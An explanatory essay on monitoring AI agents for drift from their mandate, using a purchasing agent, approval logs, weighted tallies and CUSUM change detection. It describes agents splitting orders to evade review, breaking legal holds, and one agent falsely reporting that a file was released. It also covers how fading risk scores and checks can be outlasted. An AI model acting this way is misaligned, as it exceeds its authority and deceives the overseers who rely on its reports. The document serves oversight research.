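The Invariant Measurement Layer, a proposed monitor, keeps its reference fixed. But the principal is entitled to change the mandate, and when she does, the reference has to change too. The US rule for medical devices is a good model. A manufacturer can make several small changes to a device without a new submission to the regulator, the FDA, but each time it has to compare the changed device with the version the FDA most recently cleared, not the version it sold last month. According to the law firm AGG's *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices*, manufacturers should assess multiple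 changes both separately and together. For the purchasing agent, the reference is the mandate as the manager last approved it, however many orders the agent has placed since.

Courts have had to define approval for human agents. Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, a principal who ratifies an agent's earlier acts becomes liable for them. To ratify the acts, the principal must consciously and affirmatively decide to approve them, with full knowledge of all relevant events. By that standard, a manager who signs a monthly statement of total spending has not approved the split orders hidden in it.

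Repeated conduct can also affect what an agreement means. Under the state commercial code set out in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014), one party's repeated conduct becomes relevant if the other party knows about it, has an opportunity to object and accepts it. Express terms prevail over conflicting conduct, but the conduct may show that a party waived or modified a term. The code was written for contracts between businesses, and how far a manager's silence counts as approval is a separate question. But the knowledge requirement readily applies to a manager too, so practice cannot change the reference point before she knows about it.

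The log entry for an approval needs to include its date, who gave it and exactly what it covers. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a framework for banks, has the software record each successful validation of an agent with a timestamp, the version of the tests and a hash of the system prompt. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so even a small unrecorded edit to the prompt would produce a hash that doesn't match the one in the log. Ariq and Shahid would also log any change to the set of examples used for comparison, because changing the examples changes the test.

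Permissions also need an end date. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, calls it "privilege drift" when a permission granted for one purpose silently broadens to cover another. It found many mechanisms for granting and checking permissions, but almost none for withdrawing them or letting them expire.

After a reset, the monitor should rescore the old record under the new mandate. Suppose the manager raises the cap to $550 at the start of month four. Three of that month's ten departures from the old mandate are orders between $500 and $550, which are now allowed, so seven remain, or 3.5%. That is 1.5 points above the old first-month figure of 2%, and the monitor does not flag it. But one of the first month's four departures was also an order in that range, so the first month's share under the new cap is 1.5%. The rise is then 2 points, and the monitor flags it.

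When a provider replaces an agent's base model, the agent needs a new behavioural baseline, but its mandate stays the same. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend the agent, validate it again and build a new baseline. Building that baseline from the new model's first weeks on the job is risky because the model may continue its predecessor's drift, as some models in the trading experiments did when they took over a drifted record. If the purchasing agent's new model did the same, 6% would become the baseline. The company can avoid this by testing the old and new models on the same cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a similar overlap period whenever the test cases change.

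### An exception that the agent treats as a rule

Suppose a production line stops in month two, and the manager approves a $640 order for a pump. Over the next three months, the agent places six more orders above $500 and describes each as urgent. If the monitor treats the approval as a new cap of $640, it may count none of the six as departures. If it treats the approval as covering only the pump, it still counts all six but no longer counts the pump. The narrow reading is the safer default, because the manager can easily widen it if she meant to raise the cap.

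Agents do make this mistake. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a queue of ten requests, such as requests to delete files. The seventh item was under a restriction, such as a legal hold. The third was either an ordinary item or one that had been under the same kind of restriction until someone with authority lifted it. All 13 models broke the restriction on the seventh item more often after the lifted restriction than after the ordinary item, although for two of them the difference could be due to chance. The worst affected, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, broke it in 84 of 1,536 sessions after an ordinary item and in 813 after a lifted restriction.

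The models were fairly small and answered the main tests without step-by-step reasoning, so the figures may not carry over to the strongest agents. The remedy probably does, since writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model the researchers tested. The manager's approval should therefore state "this order only" wherever the agent will read it.

Tian and colleagues also found that an agent's account is poor evidence of approval. One agent deleted a file that was still on hold, then wrote in its summary that the legal department had released the file. A monitor that relied on such summaries would reset its reference point based on an approval that nobody gave.

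Deployed software has similar faults. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined seventeen security advisories for three agent products. In twelve, an approval did not cover the action the agent took. In five, the approval remained in force after the facts it was based on had changed, for example because someone had rewritten the approved script. Santos-Grueiro would require a single valid approval to cover the exact action at the moment it takes effect. If the manager allows gloves from an unlisted shop while the approved supplier is out of stock, that permission should end when the supplier has gloves again.

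### A first month that was already off the mandate

The agent that leaves out delivery charges has a steady 6% of its orders over the cap. This rate is zero points above both references, so using the two together doesn't help. Only a comparison with the mandate itself can reveal the problem, and for that the manager has to decide what share of departures she will accept, because she can't determine it from the agent's past behaviour.

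She could check a sample of orders before using the first month as the reference. A random sample of 50 of the month's 200 orders would have about a 97% chance of including at least one of the twelve over the cap. If she finds the misreading only later, she can correct the earlier record and measure from the corrected version, as accountants do.

Even for an agent that reads its mandate correctly, a single month is an unreliable reference. An agent with a steady 2% chance of a departure per order would have between one and eight departures in most months, so the first month could set the reference anywhere from 0.5% to 4%. Several months give a better estimate, but they also give a drifting agent time to raise its own reference.

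A bad start can also hide a later decline. Suppose an agent begins at 6% while the manager is still clarifying her instructions, improves to 2% for half a year and then drifts back to 6%. It has not changed compared with its first month. The monitor could catch the decline by lowering the reference after several consecutive good months and raising it only with the manager's approval.

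## Ways of adding departures together

Once the monitor has a reference point, it has to decide how to combine the departures it finds. It has to judge orders together, because some departures, such as the split order, exist only across several orders.

### What checks on single actions miss

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a rule for agents as a function that returns the probability that the next action would break the rule. The function can depend on who the agent is, what it has done, what it proposes to do next and what other agents have done. An ordinary access permission is a special case that depends only on the agent and the type of action. It can stop an agent from sending email altogether, but it can't block email only after the agent has read a confidential database.

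Fernandez (2026) states this limit as a theorem in *From Admission to Invariants*. A trace τ is a sequence of actions, and the admissible behaviour space A₀ is the set of all traces that fit the terms of the agent's original authorisation. The enforcement signal g(τ) is 1 if a checking program reports a violation and 0 otherwise. Fernandez assumes "local observability", meaning that g depends only on checks of single actions, such as whether the agent used a forbidden tool.

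Under this assumption, no function of g can determine which traces belong to A₀. The proof takes two traces on which the checks report nothing, one inside A₀ and one outside. Since g is 0 for both, any verdict based on g alone is the same for both, so it is wrong for one.

Fernandez illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent that chooses among six tools. From its fiftieth action on, the agent gradually moves away from the safe tools. The table compares the first 50 of its 300 actions with the last 50.

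| Tool | First 50 actions | Last 50 actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe read | 36% | 16% |
| Safe query | 36% | 10% |
| Moderate write | 14% | 32% |
| Moderate send | 6% | 38% |
| Risky execute | 4% | 4% |
| Risky delegate | 4% | 0% |

The checks report nothing in either segment, although writing and sending rose from 20% of actions to 70%. To detect such shifts, Fernandez proposes the Invariant Measurement Layer, which stores a fixed record of the agent's early behaviour and computes

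D = 0.40·Dₜ + 0.35·D_c + 0.25·D_l.

Dₜ is the distance between the current mix of tools and the stored one. D_c is the average risk rating of the tools used. D_l measures how much the length of the agent's delegation chains, in which one agent passes work to another, has changed from the original. The score was 0.15 for the first segment and 0.22 for the last.

Fernandez simulated three kinds of drift, first over 300 steps and then over 1,000. In one, only the choice of tools changed. In another, the delegation chains grew longer. The third, which Fernandez calls context drift, was meant to resemble a change in the agent's prompt and also changed the choice of tools. The checks found no violations in any run, but the score always ended above the alarm threshold of 0.20.

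| Drift | Alarm in 300-step run | Final score | Alarm in 1,000-step run | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | Step 256 | 0.217 | Step 794 | 0.229 |
| Delegation | Step 130 | 0.389 | Step 336 | 0.393 |
| Context | Step 258 | 0.213 | Step 802 | 0.227 |

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem nearly follows from its assumption. If a mandate contains only rules about single actions, such as the $500 cap, checks on single actions can find every breach. The proof therefore requires a mandate with at least one condition on the whole record, such as a rule that no more than 5% of orders may go to unlisted shops. Local observability then rules out any check that could test this condition.

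The theorem does not apply to a rule that counts actions. If a program allows at most half of any fifty consecutive actions to be writes or sends, the first segment in the example passes at 20% and the last fails at 70%. Fernandez's *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) contains a similar demonstration with 500 requests for money transfers, each acceptable alone. A program that scored each request separately approved all 500. Another program used the same scoring but also counted recent requests. It approved two, then began to refer requests to a person and later to deny them. It would presumably treat a legitimate batch of 500 transfers the same way. Fernandez still classes this protocol as locally observable, which is hard to reconcile with its use of counts.

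A general distance measure is still appealing because it may detect shifts nobody anticipated, whereas a counter can detect only what its designer thought to count.

The simulations are weak evidence for the measure. The checks could not have reported a violation, because they prohibited two tools that the agent didn't have and delegation chains longer than ten, and no chain was longer than five. The score also raised the alarm late in both runs with tool drift, about four-fifths of the way through the shift, when safe tools had already fallen from three-quarters of the agent's actions to little more than a quarter. The longer run seems to have spread the same shift over more steps, so the agent took 744 actions between the start of the drift and the alarm, compared with 206 in the shorter run.

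The score also doesn't start from zero, because an agent that never changes still has an average tool risk. In the example, this term alone contributes about 0.09, so the undrifted segment was already three-quarters of the way to the threshold. Fernandez also ran the measure in two software frameworks for agents. It raised an alarm 9 steps after drift began in the first and about 126 steps after in the second, where a script stood in for the language model. Tests on agents with live models remain future work.

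In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about monitors that start afresh with each session. If what such a monitor observes has the same statistical pattern in harmful and harmless jobs, it flags both equally often, however capable it is. To catch 90% of the harmful jobs, it would have to flag 90% of the harmless ones. Keeping those same observations for longer doesn't help. The monitor needs other evidence, such as a record of which requests the principal has already refused.

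### Counts, weights and budgets

The simplest way to add departures is to count them: N = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, where xᵢ is the number of departures in month i. For the purchasing agent, N is 40 after five months. A sound agent with a steady 2% rate also reaches 40 in its tenth month, so the count means little without the number of orders.

Keeping a count takes little computing. Kaptein and colleagues point out that most practical rules need only a few running values, such as the number of steps so far and whether someone has given approval. A monitor can update these after each action without rereading the record. They propose a design and report no experiments.

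A plain count treats a $506 order and a split order as equal. A weighted sum, S = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ, gives each departure a weight for its severity. Suppose the forty departures are 12 small overspends, 24 purchases from unlisted shops and 4 split orders, with weights of 1, 2 and 5. The total is 12 + 48 + 20 = 80, and the split orders make up a quarter of it though they are a tenth of the departures.

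Britain's penalty points system for drivers is a weighted sum. Each offence adds points based on its seriousness, and the threshold is 12 points within three years, according to MyLawyer. In any weighted sum, enough small departures equal a large one. With the weights above, twenty overspends of a few dollars count as much as four split orders, and the manager has to decide whether she agrees that they should.

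The amount of money involved is a poor guide to these weights. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), the SEC's staff reject the idea that an error is immaterial just because it is below 5% of the relevant figure. A small error may matter because it hides a change in a trend, conceals an unlawful transaction or raises managers' pay. The staff also think that investors would care if managers deliberately misstated earnings by an amount just short of a threshold. A split order resembles that last case because it avoids the manager's review, though it may cost the company nothing extra.

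A spending limit replaces the weights with a unit that the departures share. The monitor could add up only the amounts above the cap, and object when the sum exceeds a budget B:

max(0, a₁ − 500) + max(0, a₂ − 500) + … + max(0, aₙ − 500) ≤ B.

If the twelve overspends average $10, they use $120 of the budget. The split orders use none of it, since each half is under $500. The purchases from unlisted shops also use none unless they exceed the cap. A budget therefore works well for overspends, but split orders and purchases from unlisted shops need other rules.

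*Agent Contracts* (2026) treats resource budgets as prohibitions and automatically ends an agent's work when the agent exceeds one. Kaptein and colleagues propose a risk budget, measured in the expected number of tasks that break a rule. This makes different departures comparable only if someone can estimate the probabilities, which the researchers list as an open problem.

An agent can exceed even a hard limit if it can act more than once between checks. Wu and colleagues prove that if the software stops an agent after counting B unauthorised irreversible actions, and the agent can take up to m such actions between checks, the total is at most B + m − 1. With a limit of five and up to three actions between checks, the agent could reach four, pass the check and take three more, for a total of seven. The guarantee holds however long the job lasts, but it covers only actions that a fixed rule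 can recognise as unauthorised.

### Comparing the mix of actions

The monitor can also compare how often an agent takes each kind of action, as Fernandez does, without first deciding which actions are departures. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(P, Q) = ½·KL(P‖M) + ½·KL(Q‖M),

where P and Q are the two distributions, M is their average and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no action.

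This measure can miss changes in rare actions. If the monitor sorts the purchasing agent's orders into proper ones and departures, the divergence between the first month (2% departures) and the fifth (6%) is only about 0.008. If the workshop starts a new project and its orders change from half gloves and half screws to 70% gloves and 30% screws, the divergence is about 0.030, almost four times as large, even though the change only reflects what the workshop needs.

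An agent's reasons can also change while its mix of decisions stays the same. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of an agent that still approves 73% of credit applications, but for different reasons than before. Comparing its decisions would not reveal the change. They would also compare the reasoning the agent writes down before each decision, though they note that this reasoning isn't always a faithful account of how the model reached the decision.

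The mix also leaves out the order of events. An agent that reads a confidential file and then sends an email has the same frequencies as one that sends the email before reading the file, though only the former could have leaked the file in that email.

### The worst state reached

Some monitors record only the severity of the most serious action so far: mₙ = max(mₙ₋₁, sₙ), where sₙ is the severity of the nth action. They can't distinguish one small overspend from forty of the same size, because the maximum is the same. They are better at catching dangerous combinations. For example, a monitor can keep one maximum for the data an agent has read and another for the tools it has used, and raise an alert when the two together make a leak possible.

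In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built a monitor of this kind that describes the agent's state in three parts. Data exposure has five levels, from no data up to credentials such as passwords. Tool escalation has four levels: reading, writing files, running code and using the network. Reversibility has three levels, depending on whether the agent's actions can be undone. Data exposure and tool escalation stay at the highest level reached so far, while reversibility is set by the latest action.

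The three parts allow 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations. Twelve rules, applied in order, assign each combination to one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. An agent that has read sensitive data is at the mild level or above. If it has also used the network and its latest action is irreversible, it is at the violated level.

These rules can flag a leak that never happened. Suppose an agent sends a harmless email, then reads a customer file, then permanently deletes a temporary file. The record now contains network use, sensitive data and an irreversible action, so the rules assign the level "violated", although no customer data left the company. The monitor also detects when an agent sends an email after reading sensitive data, but it doesn't read the email. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that some of their violations may involve agents that had properly removed the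 sensitive details.

To predict violations, the researchers treated the five levels as a Markov chain, a model in which the chances for the next step depend only on the current level. They had Claude Sonnet carry out 40 simulated tasks several times each, producing 357 traces, and estimated the chances from 285 of them. An agent at the elevated level, for instance, had an 81% chance of staying there on the next step, a 12% chance of moving to critical and a 7% chance of moving to violated. An agent at the critical level also had a 7% chance of moving to violated. An agent at the elevated level therefore has a probability of 0.07 + 0.81 × 0.07 + 0.12 × 0.07, or about 13.5%, of reaching violated within two steps. The same calculation extends to any number of steps.

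Dhodapkar and Pishori then estimated a separate chain for each type of task. They call a level a "point of no return" if the chance of a violation within five steps exceeds 85%.

| Type of task | Traces | Violations | Chance of violation within five steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56–67% |
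| System administration | 90 | 4 | Below 5% |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | Below 5% |

Only research and communication had points of no return, at the mild and elevated levels. All 100 of those traces ended in a violation, so a violation was as certain at an agent's first action as at its supposed point of no return. The label therefore shows how soon a violation is likely, rather than when the agent lost the chance to turn back.

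The finished monitor looks up the chance of a violation for the task type and current level, and intervenes if that chance is above a threshold. On the 72 traces held back for testing, it detected 94.7% of violations, with false alarms on 11.8% of safe traces, and its warnings came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. A language model that judged each step without memory detected 52.6%, with 38.2% false alarms. Showing it the three most recent actions raised detection to 57.9% and false alarms to 47.1%.

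**Flagging by task type alone does about as well.** A monitor that ignored the agent's actions and flagged every research, communication and data-handling task would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe traces (11.7%). The researchers kept the same mix of task types and violations in the test set, so this rule should catch about 36 of its 38 violations and wrongly flag about 4 of its 34 safe traces. The reported rates of 94.7% and 11.8% correspond to these same counts.

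The crude rule would also give earlier warnings, because it flags a task before the first action. The reported results therefore provide no evidence that following the agent's state improves detection. A version of the chain that also used the previous level gave the same two percentages, as one would expect if detection depended mostly on task type. To show that the state matters, the monitor would have to distinguish the 20 safe data-handling traces from the 80 violations of the same type.

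Dhodapkar and Pishori also find that every agent will violate safety if it works without supervision for long enough. This follows from how they defined the states. The risk level can't fall, the agent can always move to a higher one, and the chain has no state for a finished task. An agent at the critical level has a 7% chance of a violation at every step, so its chance of a violation within 50 steps is 97% and approaches certainty after that.

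Adding a state for finished tasks changes the result. Suppose an agent at the critical level has a 7% chance of a violation at each step and a 12% chance of finishing safely. The chance that it ever violates is then 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.12), or about 37%. The researchers note that agents normally complete their tasks and stop. Stopping protects less when an agent keeps a workshop in stock indefinitely, but such an agent also starts new purchases unrelated to old ones. If a monitor never lowered its level, it would treat every email the agent sent in June as dangerous because the agent had read a confidential file in January.

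### Whether good conduct can offset departures

Suppose the monitor adds 1 for each of the purchasing agent's departures and subtracts 0.05 for each proper order. The five monthly scores are −5.8, −3.7, −1.6, +0.5 and +2.6, which add up to −8.0. The total is negative, which counts in the agent's favour even though its rate of departures has tripled, because the negative scores from the first three months outweigh the positive scores from the last two.

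Proper orders are evidence about how often the agent departs from its mandate, so any estimate of that rate has to include them. But it is a mistake to let a surplus of proper orders offset later departures. CUSUM prevents this by resetting the total to zero whenever it would turn negative. For the same five months, the totals are then 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 3.1.

Good conduct is a weaker defense when the question is whether the agent broke its mandate. An order that is $50 under the cap doesn't make up for one that is $50 over, since the manager never asked the agent to meet an average. American accounting rules are similar. The SEC staff ask companies to consider each misstatement separately as well as their total effect. FindLaw's *Securities Litigation Alert* explains that if one misstatement is material, another that cancels it out can't "cure" it.

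If an action undoes a departure, however, the monitor can reduce its tally of harm. For example, if the agent returns the gloves to the unlisted shop and gets a refund, the company has recovered its money. The purchase should stay in the count of departures, because it still shows how the agent behaves.

### Whether old departures should fade

If departures stay in the tally forever, any agent that keeps making occasional mistakes will eventually exceed a fixed limit. The points system for drivers avoids this with its three-year window. Another way is to shrink the old total each month before adding new departures: Sₙ = λSₙ₋₁ + xₙ, where λ is the share that carries over. With λ = 0.5, the purchasing agent's tally is 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 in its first five months.

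When an agent makes a steady x departures per period, a fading tally levels off at x/(1 − λ). The agent that leaves out delivery charges makes twelve departures every month, so with λ = 0.5 its tally approaches 24 but never exceeds it. A monitor with a threshold of 25 would allow 144 departures a year indefinitely.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses similar mathematics to model drift itself. In its model, an agent drifts at a natural rate α while its contract pulls it back at a rate γ, and the expected drift settles at α/γ. The resemblance can mislead because the agent in that model actually returns toward its instructions, whereas in a fading tally only the weight the monitor gives to past departures shrinks.

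With fading, an agent, or someone manipulating it, can also gain by waiting. Wu and colleagues tested a risk score that kept 70% of its value from one session to the next and blocked certain work while it was at 0.5 or above. After a serious warning sign, the score started at 0.8 and fell to 0.56 after one session and 0.39 after two, which lifted the block even though nobody had investigated the warning. The wait was equally short however many sessions the job had left.

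When the researchers made the score permanent, waiting no longer worked. But the system had no way to clear an agent after an investigation, and in a test of how much work could continue, agents completed none of their jobs in full. Wu and colleagues conclude that a block should end through an explicit clearance of limited scope. In their design, most evidence fades, and the score stops falling only once a fixed rule has established a breach. The score also excludes actions that are merely high-impact and cases where the checker was just unsure, so that ordinary important work doesn't count against the agent later.

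The manager could keep two tallies of the purchasing agent's departures. One, in which older departures count for less, would show whether the agent is currently behaving worse than usual. The other would keep the full total, which she could use to decide whether the agent has violated its mandate. She could mark entries in this permanent tally as settled after reviewing them.

### Many departures with one cause

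Suppose an approved supplier closes for a week, and the agent buys nine items from an unlisted shop. The monitor could count nine departures or one. It needs to count all nine to total the money spent at the unlisted shop. But nine purchases are only slightly stronger evidence than one that the agent has become less reliable, because the same closure explains them all.

Statistics that treat departures as independent overstate the evidence when the departures share a cause. Kaptein and colleagues combine the probabilities of breaking several rules with the formula v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If an action has a 5% chance of breaking each of ten rules, the formula gives about a 40% chance that it breaks at least one. But if all ten violations would result from the same misunderstanding, and so occur together, the chance is only 5%.

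Under Britain's *Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988*, as it stood in June 2015, a driver who commits several offences on the same occasion gets only the penalty points for the most serious one. Offences worth three and six points therefore add six points, not nine. The court can add the points together instead, but it has to state its reasons. The risk score of Wu and colleagues similarly takes only the highest risk from each session.

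Whether driving offences count as one occasion depends on whether they arose from the same incident, not just on when they happened. In Hansard (2004), the record of debates in the British Parliament, a minister explains that offences committed on the same day but on different occasions receive separate points. The legal guide *Are multiple driving offences treated as happening on the same occasion* describes *Johnson v Finbow*, where the High Court grouped offences that a driver had committed at different moments because they arose from one incident. The court wanted to avoid a points total out of proportion to the conduct. Hong Kong's test is narrower. According to CLIC's *Calculation of points*, the offences must consist of the same, or substantially the same, act.

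A monitor could group the nine purchases during the closure as one occasion and note why. It should be more careful about grouping departures because they share a cause. The agent that leaves out delivery charges has misread its mandate once, and every overspend follows from that mistake. Counting by cause would record one departure however long the agent kept overspending, while counting by occasion would add an entry for each order and reach sixty by the end of the fifth month.

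## Detecting a lasting change in the rate of departures

A tally alone cannot show whether departures have become more frequent or the agent has only had a run of bad luck. Statisticians treat this as change-point detection. In the simplest version, observations arrive one at a time, following one probability distribution before the change and another after it. Nobody knows in advance when or whether the change will come. After each observation, the detector must either raise an alarm or wait for the next one.

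Each order the purchasing agent places is an observation, either a departure or a clean order. Suppose the agent departs from its mandate on 2% of its orders until a summary of its memory omits a rule, and on 6% after that. At 200 orders a month, departures rise from about four a month to about twelve.

### False alarms and delay

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and delay with simulated measurements whose mean shifts from 0 to 0.1 after the 500th, while the standard deviation stays at 1. The shift is too small to see in a plot, but a detector with a threshold of 2 detected it 60 measurements after it occurred. A threshold of 1 would have made the detector faster but caused a false alarm at the 112th measurement.

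The average run length is the mean wait for a false alarm. For common detectors, the wait roughly follows an exponential distribution, so many false alarms come much earlier than the average. If the average run length is 10,000 orders, or just over four years of the agent's work, the chance of a false alarm in the first year is 1 − e^(−0.24), or about 21%. A company that runs fifty such agents would get about one false alarm a month.

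The detection delay is harder to reduce to one number, because it depends on when the change happens and on the record just before it. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains that, for a given average run length, no detector has the shortest delay at every possible change point. Theorists therefore compare detectors by their worst-case delay or by some average delay.

### How a CUSUM works

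The statistician E. S. Page proposed the CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, in 1954. It gives each order a score for how much better the new rate explains it than the old rate does. The score is the log-likelihood ratio, Z = ln(probability of this observation at 6% / probability at 2%):

- a departure scores ln(0.06/0.02) = +1.099
- a clean order scores ln(0.94/0.98) = −0.0417

If orders are independent, the sum of the scores over a stretch of orders measures how strongly that stretch favours a rate of 6% over 2%, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. One departure outweighs 26 clean orders. While the rate is 2%, the average score is 0.02 × 1.099 − 0.98 × 0.0417 = −0.0189, so the sum tends to fall. At 6% the average score is +0.0267, so the sum tends to rise.

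If the monitor knew when the jump might have happened, it could add up the scores from that order onwards. Since it doesn't know, it considers every possible starting order k and keeps the largest sum:

Wₙ = max over k of (Zₖ + Zₖ₊₁ + … + Zₙ), or 0 if every such sum is negative.

The monitor does not have to recalculate all these sums after each order. The best starting point so far remains the best unless its sum has fallen below zero, in which case it is better to start afresh. This gives a simple rule for updating the total:

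Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Zₙ), with W₀ = 0.

The detector raises an alarm when Wₙ reaches a threshold h. The table shows how the total moves over a short stretch of orders.

| Orders | Change | Total afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 departure | +1.099 | 1.099 |
| 10 clean | −0.417 | 0.682 |
| 1 departure | +1.099 | 1.781 |
| 50 clean | −2.084 | 0 (reset) |
| 1 departure | +1.099 | 1.099 |

Without the reset, a year of orders at the 2% rate would bring the total to about −45. If the rate then jumped to 6%, the total would take almost 1,700 more orders to return to zero.

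The reset also gives an estimate of when the change began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) uses the standard rule, which dates the change to the observation just after the total was last zero. This starting point gives the largest sum, so it is the most likely one given the data. If an alarm followed the orders in the table with no further reset, the rule would date the change to the departure in the last row.

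Only a departure can lift the total above zero, so the estimated date always falls on a departure. After a jump to 6%, departures are about 17 orders apart on average, so an estimate a dozen orders late is normal. A chance departure shortly before the jump can also make the estimate too early. Even so, the manager can use an approximate date to decide where in the log to look for a cause, such as a memory summary or a model upgrade.

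### Setting the threshold

Gary Lorden worked out in 1971 how the threshold controls false alarms. In his argument, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky set it out, the monitor starts a separate test at every order, and each test adds up the scores from its own starting point until the sum reaches h. If the rate stays at 2%, the chance that a given test ever reaches h is at most e^(−h). Lorden proved that a detector that raises an alarm as soon as any of these tests succeeds, which is what the CUSUM does, has an average run length of at least e^h.

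To guarantee an average run length of at least 10,000 orders, the manager can therefore set h = ln 10,000 = 9.21. After the jump, the total rises by an average of I = 0.02674 per order, where I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions. The delay is about h/I = 9.21/0.02674, or 344 orders, which takes a little over seven weeks. The agent makes about 21 departures in that time.

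Because h is a logarithm, a much longer run length adds relatively little delay. Raising the guaranteed run length from 10,000 orders to 100,000 adds about 86 orders.

Lorden also proved that the CUSUM is close to the best possible detector. As the required run length γ grows, no detector that meets it can have a worst-case delay appreciably shorter than (ln γ)/I. The worst case combines the least favourable change point with the least favourable record before it. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that the CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay for any required run length γ, if its threshold makes its average run length exactly γ. Both results assume that the observations are independent, that the distributions before and after the change are known, and that the change is sudden and lasting.

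**The guarantee of 10,000 orders is very conservative.** A finer approximation puts the average run length at h = 9.21 at about 770,000 orders, or more than 300 years of the agent's work. The guarantee is much lower because it allows for a separate chance of a false alarm at every order, although tests that start at neighbouring orders usually give the same result.

Mousavi and Reynolds found a similar gap in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, for a process with 1% defective items and a CUSUM designed to detect a rise to 2.5%. Their threshold, about 4.9 on the scale used here, guarantees an average of only about 130 items before a false alarm, but the average they calculated was 29,249.

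A manager who can accept a false alarm every 10,000 orders can therefore lower the purchasing agent's threshold to about 4.9. After a jump to a 6% departure rate, the detection delay falls to roughly 160 orders, about ten of which would be departures.

### The tolerance built into the design

The CUSUM for the purchasing agent compares 2% with 6%, but the agent may settle somewhere in between. At a rate p, the average score is 1.099p − 0.0417(1 − p), which is zero at p = 3.65%. Below that rate, the total has no upward trend. Mousavi and Reynolds give the general formula for the break-even rate, where p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the rate that the design is meant to detect:

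ln[(1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)] / ln[p₁(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₁))].

An agent below the break-even rate can still cause an alarm through a chance cluster of departures, but the wait may be very long. The table gives approximate waits for h = 9.21, using the finer approximation. (It puts the delay at 6% slightly below the 344 orders from the simple formula.)

| Steady rate of departures | Average change in the total per order | Average orders before an alarm |
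| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | −0.0189 | 770,000 |
| 3% | −0.0075 | 9,000 |
| 3.65% | 0 | 2,000 |
| 4% | +0.0039 | 1,200 |
| 5% | +0.0153 | 520 |
| 6% | +0.0267 | 320 |

An agent whose departure rate rises from 2% to 3% makes 50% more departures. With this design, it would work for almost four years and make about 270 departures, on average, before an alarm. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) shows the same problem in a simulation where the detector's assumptions did not fit the data. The detector's total kept trending downwards after the change, and the delay became very long.

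The manager can narrow the tolerance by designing the CUSUM for a smaller change. If she compares 2% with 3%, the break-even rate falls to 2.47%. But each order then provides much less evidence, and with the same threshold, the simple formula gives a delay of about 4,200 orders for a jump to 3%. The new scores also detect large jumps more slowly, with a delay of about 630 orders instead of 344 for a jump to 6%. She could run both versions side by side, but this would produce more false alarms.

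CUSUMs for measurements, such as the price paid for a box of gloves, have a similar tolerance. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the usual rule of subtracting an allowance k from each deviation above the target before adding it to the total. The allowance is half the shift that the detector should catch. If the target price is $20 and the manager wants to detect a rise to $24, k is $2, and the total has no upward trend while the average price stays below $22.

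The manager should choose p₁, because it determines which increases will mostly go unreported. An engineer who enters 6% as a convenient default has decided for her that a lasting rise to 3% is not worth an alarm.

### A slow rise instead of a jump

In the original example, the agent's rate rises by one percentage point a month. Suppose the monitor uses the CUSUM for 2% against 6%, with h = 9.21. The table shows the running total of the average evidence for each month.

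| Month | Rate of departures | Evidence added | Total at month's end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | −3.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 3% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 4% | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 5% | +3.1 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 6% | +5.3 | 9.2 |

The total reaches the threshold around the end of month five, about 800 orders after the rate began to rise. Chance clusters of departures tend to keep the total slightly above these averages, so the alarm may come earlier. By then the agent has made 36 departures since the start of month two, compared with about 21 during the delay after a jump. The estimated starting date will probably be late too, because the total had no upward trend until month three, even though the rate was already rising in month two.

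Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, study changes that keep developing after they begin. Let g(n) be the total evidence expected from the first n observations after the change, if the detector knows how the change will develop. For a sudden and lasting jump, g(n) = nI, where I is the expected evidence per observation. For a growing change, g(n) curves upwards. The shortest achievable detection delay is approximately the n at which g(n) reaches ln γ, where γ is the required average run length.

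For the purchasing agent, that formula gives a delay of about 750 orders. Even a detector designed for the exact shape of the drift would detect the change only about 50 orders sooner than the ordinary CUSUM. Most of the delay comes from the drift itself, because its early stages provide little evidence. An order placed when the departure rate is 3% provides about a twelfth as much evidence as one placed when the rate is 6%.

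If the rate rises by half a percentage point a month, the ordinary CUSUM takes about 1,360 orders to raise an alarm, and the agent makes about 54 departures in that time. The slower drift therefore produces more departures before the alarm, even though the rate is lower in each month. If the rate stops rising at 3.5%, the CUSUM total never trends upward.

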